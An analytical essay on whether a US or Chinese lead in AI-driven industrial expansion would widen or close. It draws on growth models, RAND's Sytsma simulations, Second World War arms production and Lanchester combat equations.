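So far the leader and follower have mostly been equal in size, but the United States and China are not, and China is ahead on almost every measure of heavy industry. The table gives figures for 2024, except for ships (2023). Electricity figures come from China's National Bureau of Statistics, the US Energy Information Administration and, for the other countries, the energy think tank Ember. Steel figures come from the World Steel Association, robot figures from the International Federation of Robotics, and ship figures from the UN's trade agency, UNCTAD. Figures for manufacturing output, measured as value added, come from the World Bank and the US Bureau of Economic Analysis. "Allies" means the European Union, Japan and South Korea, and their totals are approximate.

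| Measure | China | United States | China as a multiple of the US | China as a multiple of the US and allies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Electricity generated, terawatt-hours | 10,100 | 4,300 | 2.3 | 1.2 |
| Increase in electricity over the year, terawatt-hours | 630 | 130 | 5 | – |
| Crude steel, million tonnes | 1,005 | 79.5 | 13 | 2.8 |
| Industrial robots installed in the year | 295,000 | 34,200 | 8.6 | 1.7 |
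| Merchant ships delivered, share of world tonnage | just over 50% | 0.1% | about 500 | about 1.2 |
| Manufacturing output, trillion dollars | 4.7 | 2.9 | 1.6 | 0.7 |

China is also the largest maker of machine tools, producing roughly a third of world output by value, though Japanese and German firms still lead in the most precise machines. The United States lags behind both China and Germany in factory robots, according to the Council on Foreign Relations. Russia would add about 7% to China's steel and 12% to its electricity, so China's lead comes almost entirely from its own industry.

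Manufacturing output is the most favourable measure for the United States, partly because it is measured in dollars. American factories make many expensive products, such as medicines and aircraft, and a tonne of ordinary steel sells for less in China. Steel and ship tonnage instead overstate China's advantage, because much Chinese steel has gone into apartment blocks and the American figure for ships excludes warships.

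Electricity is probably the best indicator of how each side will fare in the race. In Binder's model, utilities expand slowly while metals and machinery expand quickly, so a shortfall in electricity takes longest to make up, even though the gaps in steel and robots look much worse.

### How the starting ratio changes a lead

Let R be the follower's industrial base divided by the leader's on the day the leader begins automated growth. If both sides grow at rate g once they start, and the follower starts h years later, the leader's margin from then on is

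margin = e^(gh) / R.

With equal bases, a growth rate of 0.59 and a two-year head start, the margin is about 3.3. If the leader begins with half its rival's base, R is 2 and the same head start gives a margin of only 1.6, because the leader's first doubling, which takes 1.2 years at this rate, only brings it level with its rival. A fourfold margin then requires a head start of 3.5 years, compared with 2.3 years for equal bases. If the leader begins with twice its rival's base, R is 0.5 and a two-year head start gives a margin of 6.5.

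The formula makes a small leader look stronger than it is because it ignores the changeover. In Binder's model, an economy that saves half its output and builds with a half-year lag takes 4.3 years to double its electricity. The United States would match China's 2024 electricity output in just under five years. But China would keep growing even without automation. If its electricity supply kept growing at the 2024 rate of 6.7% a year, the United States would need just over six years to catch up.

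China might also complete its changeover to the fastest-growing mix of industries more quickly than the United States. It has less to rebuild, because manufacturing makes up about a quarter of its economy and a tenth of the American one. It already invests about two-fifths of its GDP, about twice the American share.

### Losing the AI race and winning the industrial one

The United States has about seven times as much AI computing as China, so the country that automates office work first could well differ from the one best placed to automate industry. According to Forethought, Davidson and MacAskill discussed in a January 2026 podcast whether authoritarian states could lose the race to AGI but still win the race to industrial dominance, and whether they have a structural advantage in an industrial explosion.

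Each side's starting industrial base may matter because the industrial race would lag behind the AI race. Forethought's *The Industrial Explosion* predicts that physical work will be automated later than cognitive work, because developers have far less data on it and machines in the real world meet obstacles that software does not. Expansion would also be slower, since even a perfect humanoid robot would take years to build by the million. That delay gives the loser of the AI race time to train its own system, buy access to one or steal one. *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* divides the race into computing power, models and applications, and counts manufacturing and weapons among future applications. A lead in computing power and models does little for industrial growth until somebody builds the factories.

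An intelligence plateau makes such a reversal more likely, because the follower has to catch up only once, and after that the leader has no lead in intelligence to offset the follower's larger industrial base.

Binder's changeover times show how much of a late start a country could make up by saving more and building faster. An economy that saves 30% of its output and builds with a one-year lag takes 6.7 years to double its electricity supply. One that saves 50% and builds with a half-year lag takes 4.3 years. If the first were the United States and the second China, China could begin 2.4 years later, finish its first doubling at the same time, and still have more than twice as much electricity as the United States. Both times come from a model of the American economy, so they illustrate the effect of saving more and building faster but do not forecast either country's path.

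Some historical evidence suggests that authoritarian governments build heavy industry faster. *Regimes and industrialization* uses data on most countries over 200 years and concludes that industrialisation is one of the few areas in which autocracies may have a significant advantage. It proposes that autocrats differ from democratic leaders in the social groups they depend on, the threats to their security and the policy tools they have. The finding is a tendency across many countries, most of them far poorer than the United States or modern China. Still, a changeover with frozen technology resembles past industrialisation in one important way, because the methods already exist and the task is to divert output from consumers into steel and power stations.

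A dictatorship may still build machines that aren't useful. Planners who punish bad news may learn too late that a part is missing, and they can build too many robot plants, as some have done with apartment blocks. Democracies have also diverted output on a huge scale, as the United States did in the Second World War, when its voters believed the danger was real. An authoritarian state's main advantage may be that it can start before there is an emergency.

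### Allies, capital and invention

The United States could remove most of its disadvantage in the starting ratio if it and its allies acted as one economy. Together with the European Union, Japan and South Korea, it produces about one and a half times China's manufacturing output and almost as much electricity as China. South Korea and Japan build over two-fifths of the world's merchant ships. But the United States would have to share the AI that gives it its lead and trust governments that may not want the race at all, whereas China can use its own factories without such a bargain. An ally could also decide that selling to both sides was safer.

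Capital markets are another American strength. Companies are building AI infrastructure without a government telling them to, and investors worldwide can fund more. Markets also respond quickly to shortages, since a high price for electrical transformers attracts more manufacturers. But money helps most before the changeover begins. After that, machine-tool makers are already working at full capacity, so extra funding mostly raises their prices.

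Whether freer societies gain an advantage from innovation depends on the kind of plateau. *Democracy's Unique Advantage in Growth* (2018) argues that liberty helps growth by encouraging people to innovate, and finds strong support in data on developing countries from 1970 to 2010. If research continues after AI levels off, freer societies might direct their AI researchers better and adopt more of their findings, and a country that improved its factories faster could overcome a smaller initial industrial base. If technology is frozen, this advantage disappears, while China's advantage in steel and electricity remains.

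Even if research continues, it may help democracies less than it used to. The evidence for their past advantage concerns human inventors, who need freedom to disagree with officials and to profit from their ideas. Nobody knows whether lacking these freedoms would also hold back AIs doing research for an authoritarian state. The state could let the AIs debate technical questions, such as those in metallurgy, and still ban political debate among its people.

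## When a lead widens and when it closes

The head start and each side's starting base determine how far ahead the leader is once both sides have automated. After that, how the lead changes depends mainly on whether a larger economy also grows faster.

### Equal growth rates

If both sides grow at the same steady rate, the margin never changes. With the doubling time d in place of the growth rate, the earlier formula becomes

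margin = 2^(h/d) / R,

where h is the head start and R the follower's starting base divided by the leader's. Between equals, a margin of 10 takes 3.3 doublings, which means a head start of 3.3 years if output doubles every year and 5.5 years if it doubles every 20 months.

When a leader and a follower grow at the same rate, the ratio between them stays constant but the difference in numbers grows. A leader with 4 million robots is 3 million ahead of a follower with 1 million, and after both fleets double three times, it is 24 million ahead. The follower stays the same number of years behind. If the leader has a two-year head start, the follower will have as many robots in two years as the leader has today.

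The margin holds only while both sides reinvest equally. If a leader with a margin of 4 starts putting half of its net output into weapons, so that it grows at 0.4 a year while the follower grows at 0.8, the follower's industry catches up in three and a half years. The leader must therefore give up growth to build more than a few weapons, and then has a limited time in which to use them.

### Growth that speeds up

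Forethought expects growth to accelerate after AGI, because the loop in which output buys more AI and robots, which then produce more output, would add to feedback loops that already exist. The essay illustrates the idea with a hyperbolic equation,

Y(t) = Y0 / (1 − kY0t),

where Y0 is output at the start and k is a constant. Differentiating gives dY/dt = kY², so the growth rate is kY. An economy twice as large grows twice as fast, and each doubling takes half as long as the one before.

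Suppose two economies of sizes 1.5 and 1 do not trade with each other. If k is 0.1, the larger starts out growing at 15% a year and the smaller at 10%.

| Year | Larger economy | Smaller economy | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.5 | 1.0 | 1.5 |
| 4 | 3.8 | 1.7 | 2.3 |
| 6 | 15 | 2.5 | 6 |
| 6.5 | 60 | 2.9 | 21 |
| 6.6 | 150 | 2.9 | 51 |

Under the equation, the larger economy's output becomes infinite after six years and eight months. That is impossible, so the equation can only describe the years before some limit takes hold. The smaller economy takes 3.3 years to reach the larger one's starting size, and it stays 3.3 years behind. The ratio of their outputs rises because each doubling takes less time than the last, so more doublings fit into those 3.3 years.

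Forethought gives a similar example at today's growth rates. A country whose GDP is 50% larger than its rival's is 14 years ahead if both grow at 3% a year. If both follow the same accelerating path until GDP doubles every two years, the 14-year lead amounts to seven doublings, and the leader's GDP is 128 times its rival's.

This argument fails if technology is frozen, because Binder's self-reproduction rate does not rise with the size of the economy. Growth accelerates only if each dollar of capital produces more than before, which requires better technology. Poorer ore would slow growth. If each side mined its own deposits, the leader would reach the poor ore first and its margin would shrink. But if both sides bought from the same world market, the leader would buy up the cheap ore and the follower would have to pay more.

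If research continues, growth can accelerate, because a larger economy can run more AI researchers. Nobody knows how strong this effect would be, since new ideas may become harder to find. Halving the doubling time at every doubling is an extreme assumption. A milder one is that the first doubling takes a year and each later one takes 9% less time than the one before. A leader with a two-year head start over an equal rival would then lead by a factor of 4.3 when the rival begins, 8 after three years, and 19 after five.

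The leader would be about 80 times its original size by the time its margin reached 8. Binder's estimates for copper and oil suggest that present methods could not support an economy nearly that large, so the leader's researchers would have to find substitutes as it grew. If the race ends after two or three doublings, mild acceleration adds little to the initial lead.

### Trade, self-sufficiency and precedent

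Countries that trade with each other grow more like one economy, so accelerating growth favours the largest trading bloc, not necessarily the largest country. The United States produces about a quarter of world output. If it stopped trading while other countries kept trading with each other, the other three-quarters would outgrow it. Forethought concludes that a country or bloc needs more than half of world output to outgrow the rest of the world.

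One country might reach that threshold through its lead in AI, according to the essay. Britain's share of world output rose from 1% to 8% between 1500 and 1900. If AI multiplied American output eightfold relative to everyone else's, the United States would produce about 70% of world output. The same gain would give China two-thirds. The comparison is weak because Britain took four centuries and started from a tiny share. An eightfold gain for a country that already produces a quarter of world output would require a far larger shift of real production.

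Which side is above the threshold depends on the measure of output. The United States and its allies already produce about half of the world's GDP, but GDP includes services such as haircuts and insurance, which do little for industrial growth. China produces far more steel than the whole bloc.

With steady growth there is no threshold, because being large brings no extra growth. A country that cannot buy parts abroad may still grow more slowly.

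No country makes everything an industrial expansion needs, and chips are the hardest input to make alone. Forethought imagines that a sudden end to trade would cut every country's output to a third. If all countries suffered equally, their relative sizes would not change. The essay considers the loss small because output might eventually double every week, which would soon make up for it. Under a plateau, output might double only once a year, and recovering from a threefold loss would take 19 months. If only the leader suffered the loss, it would give up most of a two-year head start. Separating gradually would lose less output, and Forethought considers it more plausible. A leader that could manage alone might not need to separate, since it could get better terms by threatening to.

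Members of a bloc might also hesitate because they fear each other. Suppose 100 people each control an equal share of the economy, and 51 of them exclude the other 49 and outgrow them. Then 26 of the 51 could do the same to the remaining 25, and so on. People who foresee this may prefer that nobody starts. Forethought thinks a common ideology could hold a bloc together, and that a single country could use its government to stop any faction from breaking away. If growth is steady, there is no threshold and no such worry, because 26 people gain no growth advantage by excluding 25.

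### Copying the leader

A country behind the technological frontier can adopt methods that others spent years discovering, which is how Japan and later China grew much faster than the United States. Forethought expects the same to happen after AGI. The Chinese developers of the model DeepSeek-R1 copied and improved on American training techniques. When OpenAI announced o1, a model that spends extra computation on reasoning before it answers, one published graph made such systems much easier to reproduce. Competitors can also buy a robot and take it apart to learn how it is built.

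Companies have good reason to help the technology spread. AI labour is most valuable when combined with factories, manual workers and raw materials, and most of these are outside the United States. An American AI company could earn a great deal by directing workers in existing German factories to build robots. Those robots, and the next generation they built, would be in Germany. Each sale benefits buyer and seller, but the buyer's country also learns how to make the product, and neither company has to take that into account.

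A government that wanted to outgrow the world would therefore have to stop its own companies from making profitable sales, some of them to friendly democracies. Forethought thinks this would take a large, well-coordinated effort and names two groups that might make one: a small faction that has seized power, and a bloc of the United States and its allies trying to outgrow authoritarian countries. Export controls on chips are a first step towards an effort by such a bloc.

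If technology is frozen at the plateau, the follower has to copy the leader's AI and its designs for robots and automated plants only once, and the sooner it gets them, the shorter the leader's head start. If research continues, the follower has to keep copying. Suppose the leader's newest methods let its industry grow at a continuous rate of 0.7 a year, while the follower, always using somewhat older methods, grows at 0.5. The ratio of the leader's industry to the follower's then rises by about 22% a year and doubles every three and a half years, though it would rise faster without the copying.

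Kokotajlo (2019), an AI forecaster, argued that copying might be too slow to stop a single project from gaining a decisive strategic advantage, even in a "soft takeoff", in which AI changes the world as the Industrial Revolution did but 10 to 100 times faster. Many people had thought such gradual progress would prevent this. Leaks and espionage happen at human speed, because spies have to recruit sources, and engineers have to buy a rival's product, take it apart and work out how to make it. If invention became 100 times faster and copying did not, each copy would be obsolete before it reached the market. A lead of 0.3 to 3 years could then be worth as much as a 30-year lead at the ordinary pace. In his toy model, the leading project also keeps its own innovations secret but uses other projects' innovations, which lengthens its lead.

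*Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA* explains an important flaw that its author later found in his original argument. A lead in time shrinks when everyone's progress speeds up. If a project is three years ahead, its rivals need three years at the current pace to discover what it already knows. Once research everywhere runs ten times faster, they need less than four months. The lead lasts only if the leading project does much of the research itself. He still thought that a company doing about 30% of the strategically relevant research at the start of a takeoff lasting several years would probably be doing enough to keep its lead.

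In Forethought's example, by contrast, the lead stays at 14 years however fast growth becomes. The two results are compatible because Forethought's countries grow only from their own output, whereas Kokotajlo's projects draw on research done everywhere. Faster research worldwide shrinks a lead in knowledge but not a lead in factories and power stations, which a follower still has to build even once it knows how. A scale advantage is therefore slower to gain than a lead in ideas but harder for a rival to copy.

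Kokotajlo has since used the point about human speed against Forethought's objection, but he accepts that copying would speed up almost as much as inventing if other countries had an equally capable AI workforce. After a plateau, they would have one as soon as their AI reached human level. The follower's AI engineers could then take apart the leader's products as fast as the leader's AI engineers designed new ones. Growth would also be slower than Kokotajlo imagines. If output doubles every year, a follower that needs a year to copy a product falls one doubling behind. That is a serious handicap, but its copies would still be far from worthless.

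His argument about secrecy holds up better, because it would also apply to AI of ordinary human ability. Once AI does the research, few people, if any, need to know the important secrets, so spies have almost nobody to recruit. A leader that sold no products abroad could keep its methods secret for longer than any company can now, though it would lose the income from those sales.

### Limits to growth and unclaimed resources

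Every expanding economy eventually reaches a limit. If the two sides have equal resources and the leader stops growing first, the follower reaches the same size after a delay equal to the leader's head start, and the lead disappears. Forethought suggests that the leader could prevent this by seizing resources that nobody owns yet. The largest of these is sunlight in space, because only about a billionth of the Sun's energy reaches the Earth. A country that produced 90% of world output and claimed 90% of the solar system would make its temporary lead permanent.

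It is less clear that a country could become dominant this way. If a country with 60% of world output could take only 60% of the new resources, its share would stay the same. Other countries would know what was at stake and compete for their part. Forethought leaves open whether the first to arrive could take nearly everything.

If technology is frozen, nobody can collect solar energy in space on that scale, and even with continued research, this would come long after the first doublings. Mines and oil fields are accessible sooner. A leader could slow a later follower by buying up the best remaining copper deposits, which would require no new technology.

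A single company would have to expand much faster. In an essay, Forethought supposes that one company gains a monopoly on the best AI, acquires $1 trillion of physical capital and then has nine months before a rival catches up. The rest of the world owns about $400 trillion. To overtake it in that time, the company would have to double its capital every month. At one doubling a year, it would need more than eight and a half years even if the rest of the world did not grow, and rivals could match its AI long before then. Forethought considers success plausible but unlikely. A later note gives higher odds because it starts from the end of a software intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves AI, but an intelligence plateau at human level rules out that starting point.

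### A model of two competing blocs

The most detailed attempt to separate leads that last from leads that fade comes from RAND, where Sytsma (2026), in *Decisive Economic Advantage*, modelled a leader and a follower with AI that can fully replace human labour. He follows three gaps between them. The technology gap T is the difference in how productive their methods are, the deployment gap D is the difference in how widely they use AI, and the hardware gap H is the difference in the chips, data centres and power they have to run it. Each gap is the logarithm of a ratio, so 0 means parity, 0.69 means the leader has twice as much, and 4.6 means a hundred times as much. The gaps change as follows:

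dT/dt = φ + λT × T + β × min(D, H)

dD/dt = ξ + ρ × T + λD × D − τ × max(D − H, 0)

dH/dt = ψ + μ × I + λH × H

I is the gap in income per head. If investors respond quickly to differences in productivity, I equals T + D when hardware is plentiful and T + H when it is scarce. The terms φ, ξ and ψ represent the leader's initial advantage, which fades after 3 to 24 months. The other quantities determine what happens afterwards.

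| Symbol | What it measures | Range per year |
|---|---|---|
| λT | Whether a technology gap closes (negative) or feeds on itself (positive) | −0.30 to 0.50 |
| λD | How fast a deployment gap closes | −0.36 to −0.09 |
| λH | How fast a hardware gap closes | −0.37 to −0.10 |
| β | How much using AI widely improves technology | 0 to 1 |
| ρ | How much better technology increases the use of AI | 0 to 1 |
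| μ | How much higher income speeds up investment in hardware | 0.003 to 0.1 |
| τ | How strongly a hardware shortage holds back deployment | 0.1 to 0.9 |

Sytsma calls a lead a decisive economic advantage when these equations are unstable, meaning that a small gap grows instead of shrinking. This can happen in three ways. If λT is positive, better technology helps the leader improve it further, as in an intelligence explosion. If λT is negative, so that technology leaks to the follower, the gap can still grow through a flywheel in which wide use of AI improves it and better AI spreads further. With plentiful hardware, the flywheel outruns the leaks when

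βρ > λT × λD.

When hardware is scarce, a reinvestment loop can do the same. The leader's higher income buys more hardware, the hardware runs more AI, and the experience improves technology. The gap then grows when

βμ > λT × (λH + μ).

Four sets of illustrative values show how differently a lead can develop. With each set, the leader has the same advantage for six months, and the simulation then runs for 20 years.

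| Scenario | λT, λD, λH | β | ρ | μ | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scaling wall | −0.25 each | 0.05 | 0.1 | 0.01 | Quick return to parity |
| Stable gap | −0.15 each | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.05 | A lasting but limited gap |
| Flywheel | −0.20 each | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.1 | The gap keeps growing |
| Intelligence explosion | 0.10, −0.10, −0.10 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.15 | The gap grows fast |

An intelligence plateau is not enough to close a lead. The lead does disappear in the scaling wall scenario, which sounds like a plateau. In the flywheel scenario, AI is about as productive as people and technology leaks to the follower almost as fast, yet the gap keeps growing because each side learns so much from using AI. Which scenario a plateau resembles depends on how much there is left to learn once AI has stopped improving. For example, factories could still learn to waste less steel or repair robots sooner.

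Each gap is the logarithm of a ratio, so an unstable gap produces enormous ratios. If the logarithm doubles every five years, a twofold lead becomes fourfold after five years, sixteenfold after ten and 256-fold after fifteen. No real economy could follow such a path for long. Sytsma notes that if the follower tried harder to catch up as the gap widened, the gap would level off at a very large but finite size.

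### What the simulations produced

Nobody has measured most of these quantities for AGI, so Sytsma ran 4,000 simulations with values drawn at random from the ranges. He varied how long the initial advantage lasted and whether investment adjusted quickly or slowly, and recorded how often the gap in income per head reached a hundredfold within 20 years.

| Length of initial advantage | Gap closes, quick / slow investment | Hundredfold gap, quick / slow investment |
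|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 20% / 24% | 46% / 39% |
| 6 months | 20% / 22% | 53% / 45% |
| 12 months | 21% / 20% | 57% / 46% |
| 24 months | 22% / 20% | 62% / 58% |

A longer initial advantage makes a hundredfold gap more common but has little effect on how often the lead fades. Slow investment delays the divergence but does not prevent it. The remaining simulations, between 16% and 38% in each group, are formally unstable but fall short of a hundredfold gap. In these, the leader's income is on average only 30% higher after 20 years. Many outcomes that meet the formal definition of a decisive economic advantage would therefore not look decisive to people living through them.

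These percentages depend on the ranges, so they are not probabilities. λT is drawn uniformly from −0.30 to 0.50, so it is positive in about five-eighths of the simulations. Whenever it is positive, technology improves itself and the system is unstable. Sytsma based the upper limit on estimates of a software intelligence explosion. He assumed that AI would speed up software progress fourfold, that half of that progress would matter for technology in general, and that the leader would keep a quarter of the speed-up.

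A plateau removes the reason for those positive values. Of the 2,024 simulations that reach a hundredfold gap, 1,942 have a positive λT. The reinvestment loop accounts for 80 of the other 82, and the flywheel for two. About 1,500 simulations should have drawn a negative λT, so only about 5% of the simulations with a negative λT reach a hundredfold gap, and in more than half the lead fades. The flywheel is rare because AI soon spreads until it runs short of hardware, and then reinvestment takes over.

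Gaps also take longer to grow without an intelligence explosion. With self-improving technology, a hundredfold gap takes about 10 years on average, and the other mechanisms usually take longer. Binder's economy could double several times in that period. A leader that needs only a fourfold or tenfold margin may reach it through its head start long before the feedback in Sytsma's equations has much effect.

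### Whether reinvestment is enough

The reinvestment loop comes closest to the idea of winning through scale, because the leader turns higher income into more hardware. The equations show that this cannot sustain a growing gap without learning. Suppose using AI does not improve technology, so that β is zero, and technology leaks to the follower, so that λT is negative. The technology gap then shrinks to nothing once the initial advantage ends. If hardware is scarce, the hardware gap left behind obeys

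dH/dt = (μ + λH) × H.

A hardware gap grows only if μ is larger than the rate at which the gap closes by itself. The largest μ in Sytsma's table is 0.1, and the slowest closing rate is also 0.1, so the gap at best stays constant. His text gives a slightly lower closing rate of 0.09, at which the logarithm of the gap could grow by 1% a year, turning a twofold lead into a 2.3-fold one after 20 years. The same condition applies when investment is slow, and if hardware is plentiful the gap always closes. Within these ranges, reinvestment produces a decisive economic advantage only when it also improves the leader's technology.

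When technology is frozen, β is zero and a hardware lead fades in this model, whereas the head-start formula keeps it constant. The difference comes from λH, which is negative throughout Sytsma's range and halves the logarithmic gap in about two to seven years, reducing a fourfold lead to twofold. He derived the range from how long companies take to build chip plants and data centres. Those times show how quickly the follower can add capacity, but the leader is building too. Unless the follower invests a larger share of its output, builds faster or buys from the leader, it has no obvious way to close the gap. A constant lead is therefore the better assumption for two rivals with the same technology and willingness to invest.

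The model also measures income per head, whereas arms production depends on total output. China has about four times as many people as the United States, so at equal income per head it would produce about four times as much. The United States would need about four times China's income per head to match its total output, and a hundredfold lead per head would give it a lead of about 25 to 1 in total. The head-start formula avoids this problem because it compares the industrial bases directly.

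### Stopping a lead from growing

Sytsma also tested whether a follower could still act once the leader's income per head was five times its own. He reran the simulations that had reached a hundredfold gap, changing some of the values when the gap became fivefold.

"Full-stack denial" represents tight restrictions on chips, supply chains and infrastructure. At medium strength, it cuts both β and μ by a fifth, worsens the effect of hardware shortages, and makes technology and hardware gaps close somewhat faster. "Ecosystem containment" represents attempts to keep the leader's AI out of other countries' markets, for instance through technical standards and procurement rules. It weakens the flywheel but does not change investment in hardware. The weak version of each policy makes these changes half as large, and the strong version makes them one and a half times as large.

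| Hundredfold gaps avoided by year 20 | Weak | Medium | Strong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Denial, with an intelligence explosion | 3% | 6% | 12% |
| Containment, with an intelligence explosion | 0.3% | 0.6% | 0.8% |
| Denial, without one | 30% | 68% | 93% |
| Containment, without one | 10% | 15% | 19% |

Denial works much better without an intelligence explosion because the feedback then passes through hardware and deployment, which the restrictions affect directly. Where denial does not prevent the hundredfold gap, it delays it by an average of 2.6 to 6.9 years, depending on the strength of the restrictions. The results without an explosion come from only about 80 simulations, but the contrast is large enough to take seriously.

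Sytsma concludes that acting early matters more than acting forcefully. His results support this best for intelligence explosions, where strong denial works in about a quarter of cases if it begins early and much less often if it begins later. Without an explosion, strong denial works almost equally well over a range of early starting points, and weak denial fails most of the time. After a plateau, a follower that noticed the danger late might therefore still have time if it could impose severe restrictions.

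The simulations do not show how a follower could impose restrictions on the leader. Today's chip controls restrict the country that is behind in AI. A follower with a fifth of the leader's income per head can deny the leader only what the leader cannot make or buy elsewhere. If China were that follower, its hold on rare-earth processing would give it some leverage, but only until the leader built its own processing plants.

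## How industrial output becomes military power

A state cannot fight with machine tools and power stations. It has to turn part of its output into weapons, move them to the front and find people or machines to operate them, and a leader's margin can shrink at every step. Leaving aside losses and the weapons each side starts with, the number of usable weapons at the front is roughly

W = Y × a × T × d × u.

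Y is yearly industrial output, a is the share that goes into arms, and T is the number of years of production after factories have retooled. The fraction of finished weapons that reaches the front is d, and the fraction with a crew or a controller is u.

Suppose the leader's industry is four times as large as the follower's. If the leader puts 20% of its output into arms and the follower 40%, the leader makes only twice as many weapons. If the leader can get only half of its weapons across an ocean, while the follower fights at home and can use all of its own, the two sides have the same number of weapons at the front. The speed of retooling also matters. Two years after both sides decide to arm, a side that took six months to convert its factories has had 18 months of production, while a side that took a year has had 12.

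The faster industry grows, the less existing arsenals matter. If an economy doubles every year and always devotes the same share of its output to weapons, half of all the weapons it has ever made are less than a year old. A follower that starts with the larger arsenal would therefore lose that advantage within a few doublings, provided the leader was building weapons throughout.

### The American build-up of 1940 to 1944

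The United States in the Second World War is the best-measured case of a large economy converting to arms production. *The economics of World War II* (Harrison 1998) gives the military share of national income and the output of combat aircraft. *Resource mobilization for World War II* (Harrison 1988) reproduces munitions estimates by Raymond Goldsmith, a former planner at the War Production Board.

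| Year | Military share of national income | Munitions output, billion dollars at 1944 prices | Combat aircraft built |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1940 | 2% | 1.5 | – |
| 1941 | 11% | 4.5 | 1,400 (December only) |
| 1942 | 31% | 20 | 24,900 |
| 1943 | 42% | 38 | 54,100 |
| 1944 | 42% | 42 | 74,100 |

US munitions output rose 28-fold in four years during the Second World War. In 1941 it was about a tenth of its peak, and in 1943, two years after the country entered the war, it reached 90% of the peak. The economy grew by about 60% over the same four years, so most of the increase came from diverting existing output to munitions.

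A country that is behind in industry can still increase its weapons output by diverting more of its industry to arms. Raising the arms share from 2% to 42% would multiply weapons output by 21 without any industrial growth, which is more than four doublings of its economy would achieve at a constant arms share. The leader can do this too, but if it has already armed heavily, it has less left to divert. An industrial lead is therefore a poor guide to who has more weapons unless both sides mobilise to the same degree.

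The American case was also unusually easy, because the country had a great deal of idle capacity before the war and no enemy bombed its factories. An economy in the middle of Binder's changeover would have no idle capacity. Even so, American planners made serious mistakes, which the country was rich enough to withstand. In March 1942 army officers warned that it would have "guns without gun sights, tanks without guns" (Harrison 2019, *World War II*, lecture slides).

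A smaller economy can make more weapons than a larger one. Soviet GDP in 1942 was about two-thirds of Germany's, and both countries spent a little over 60% of national income on the war. Yet Soviet factories built 24,400 tanks and self-propelled guns to Germany's 6,200, and nearly twice as many combat aircraft. The tank figures overstate the Soviet lead in weapons production because the Soviet Union put much less into its navy, but its total munitions output was still about 35% higher. Harrison finds that the Soviet Union spent 2.6 times as much on munitions as on military pay, while Germany spent slightly less on munitions than on pay. Soviet factories also mass-produced a few standard designs, while German firms still relied on craft methods and kept improving their products, which limited output.

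### Numbers against quality

How much is a larger number of weapons worth if the enemy's are better? The usual starting point is a pair of equations by Frederick Lanchester, a British engineer who wrote during the First World War. MacKay (2005), in *Lanchester combat models*, derives them for R red units and G green units. Each red unit destroys r green units in a given time, and each green unit destroys g red ones, so that

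dR/dt = −gG and dG/dt = −rR.

Dividing one equation by the other and integrating shows that rR² − gG² stays constant throughout the battle. If this quantity is positive at the start, green runs out of units first and red wins. A side's fighting strength is therefore the quality of its units multiplied by the square of their number, which is Lanchester's square law.

In a fight between 2,000 red machines and 1,000 green ones that are each four times as effective, the two sides are equally strong. A force's strength is the effectiveness of each machine times the square of the number of machines, so red's is 1 × 2,000², or 4 million, and green's is 4 × 1,000², also 4 million. Twice the numbers therefore offset a fourfold edge in quality. The number is squared because a larger force fires more shots and also spreads the enemy's fire over more targets.

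Under the linear law, strength is quality multiplied by the unsquared number of units. Green has a strength of 4,000 against red's 2,000 and wins with half its force intact. The two laws also imply very different losses for the winner. When 2,000 machines fight 1,000 of equal quality, the larger force loses 268 under the square law and 1,000 under the linear law.

The square law fits a fight in which everyone can see the enemy, aim, and switch to a new target after each kill. The linear law fits hand-to-hand combat, where only a limited number can fight at once, and artillery fire by gunners who know roughly where the enemy is but cannot see individual targets. MacKay adds a case that resembles a swarm attacking a well-equipped defender. A small, superior force facing a crowd finds targets easily, while most of the crowd cannot find anything to shoot at. Fighting strength then grows only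 in proportion to numbers, at least early in the battle, even though both sides aim.

Under the square law, dividing a force can turn victory into defeat. If each green machine is three times as effective as a red one, 2,000 red machines fighting together beat 1,000 green ones, and 1,000 red machines survive. If green can fight the red machines in two groups of 1,000, one after the other, green wins and keeps 577. Narrow straits, small ports and scattered airfields can divide an attacking force this way, so a leader with the larger army may still be outnumbered wherever it lands.

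### How poorly battles fit the equations

The battle of Iwo Jima in 1945 is the standard example of the square law fitting a real battle. *The Least Action-Augmented Lanchester Model* (2025) cites a re-analysis in which the square law explained over 99% of the variation in American troop strength. But the linear law explained 90% and a logarithmic version 94%, because many curves fit data in which one side's strength simply falls over 36 days.

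Lanchester's laws fit larger land battles much less well. Lucas and Turkes (2004), in *Fitting Lanchester Equations to the Battles of Kursk and Ardennes*, used detailed daily data and found that none of the basic laws fitted well or consistently outperformed the others. *Attrition Models of the Ardennes Campaign* (1998) reached the same conclusion about the linear and square laws after adding data on air sorties. Hartley and Helmbold (1995) could fit the square law to the Inchon–Seoul campaign in Korea only by treating the campaign as three successive battles, and an assumption of constant casualties then fitted just as well.

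In *Lanchester equations have been weighed* (2016), Christopher Lawrence of The Dupuy Institute, which built many of the datasets, counts nine tests that the equations failed and concludes that they do not apply to ground combat. Most of these tests use the same two battles, Kursk and the Ardennes, so they are not fully independent. Still, none of them shows that the square law holds on land.

In a more general version of the equations, a force's strength is the quality of its units multiplied by their number raised to a power estimated from battle data. That power is 2 in the square law and 1 in the linear law. MacKay reports one analysis of a range of battles that implies a power of about 0.7. Twice the numbers would then offset only a 1.6-fold advantage in quality, and offsetting a fourfold advantage would take about seven times the numbers. The best-fitting values vary so widely between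 battles that MacKay thinks such models are of little use for predicting a particular one.

All these battles involved soldiers who could hide, panic or retreat. Battles between machines that never panic might fit the simple equations more closely, but nobody has enough data on such battles to know.

### Whether the richer side wins

Studies of many conflicts find only a weak connection between material strength and outcomes. *Prediction, Proxies, and Power* (Carroll and Kenkel, 2019) found that the usual measure of relative military power, a ratio built from population, industry and armed forces, is barely better than random guessing at predicting how military disputes end. A machine learning model that the paper built from the same data predicted far better, so material strength does help predict outcomes, but reducing it to a single ratio loses most of that information.

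Results for individual battles are similar. The political scientist Michael Beckley studied 381 battles since 1900 and found that income per head predicted the winner better than any other single measure, according to a summary in the Wilson Quarterly (2010). Troop numbers, weapon counts and defence budgets predicted the winner no better than chance. Beckley (2010) was responding to scholars who attribute military effectiveness to non-material causes such as democracy and culture.

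The weak connection between material advantage and victory is partly a selection effect. A hopelessly outmatched state usually gives way without fighting, so most recorded battles are ones in which the weaker side had some reason to expect success. These battles are poor evidence of what would happen if one side had an advantage of ten or twenty to one.

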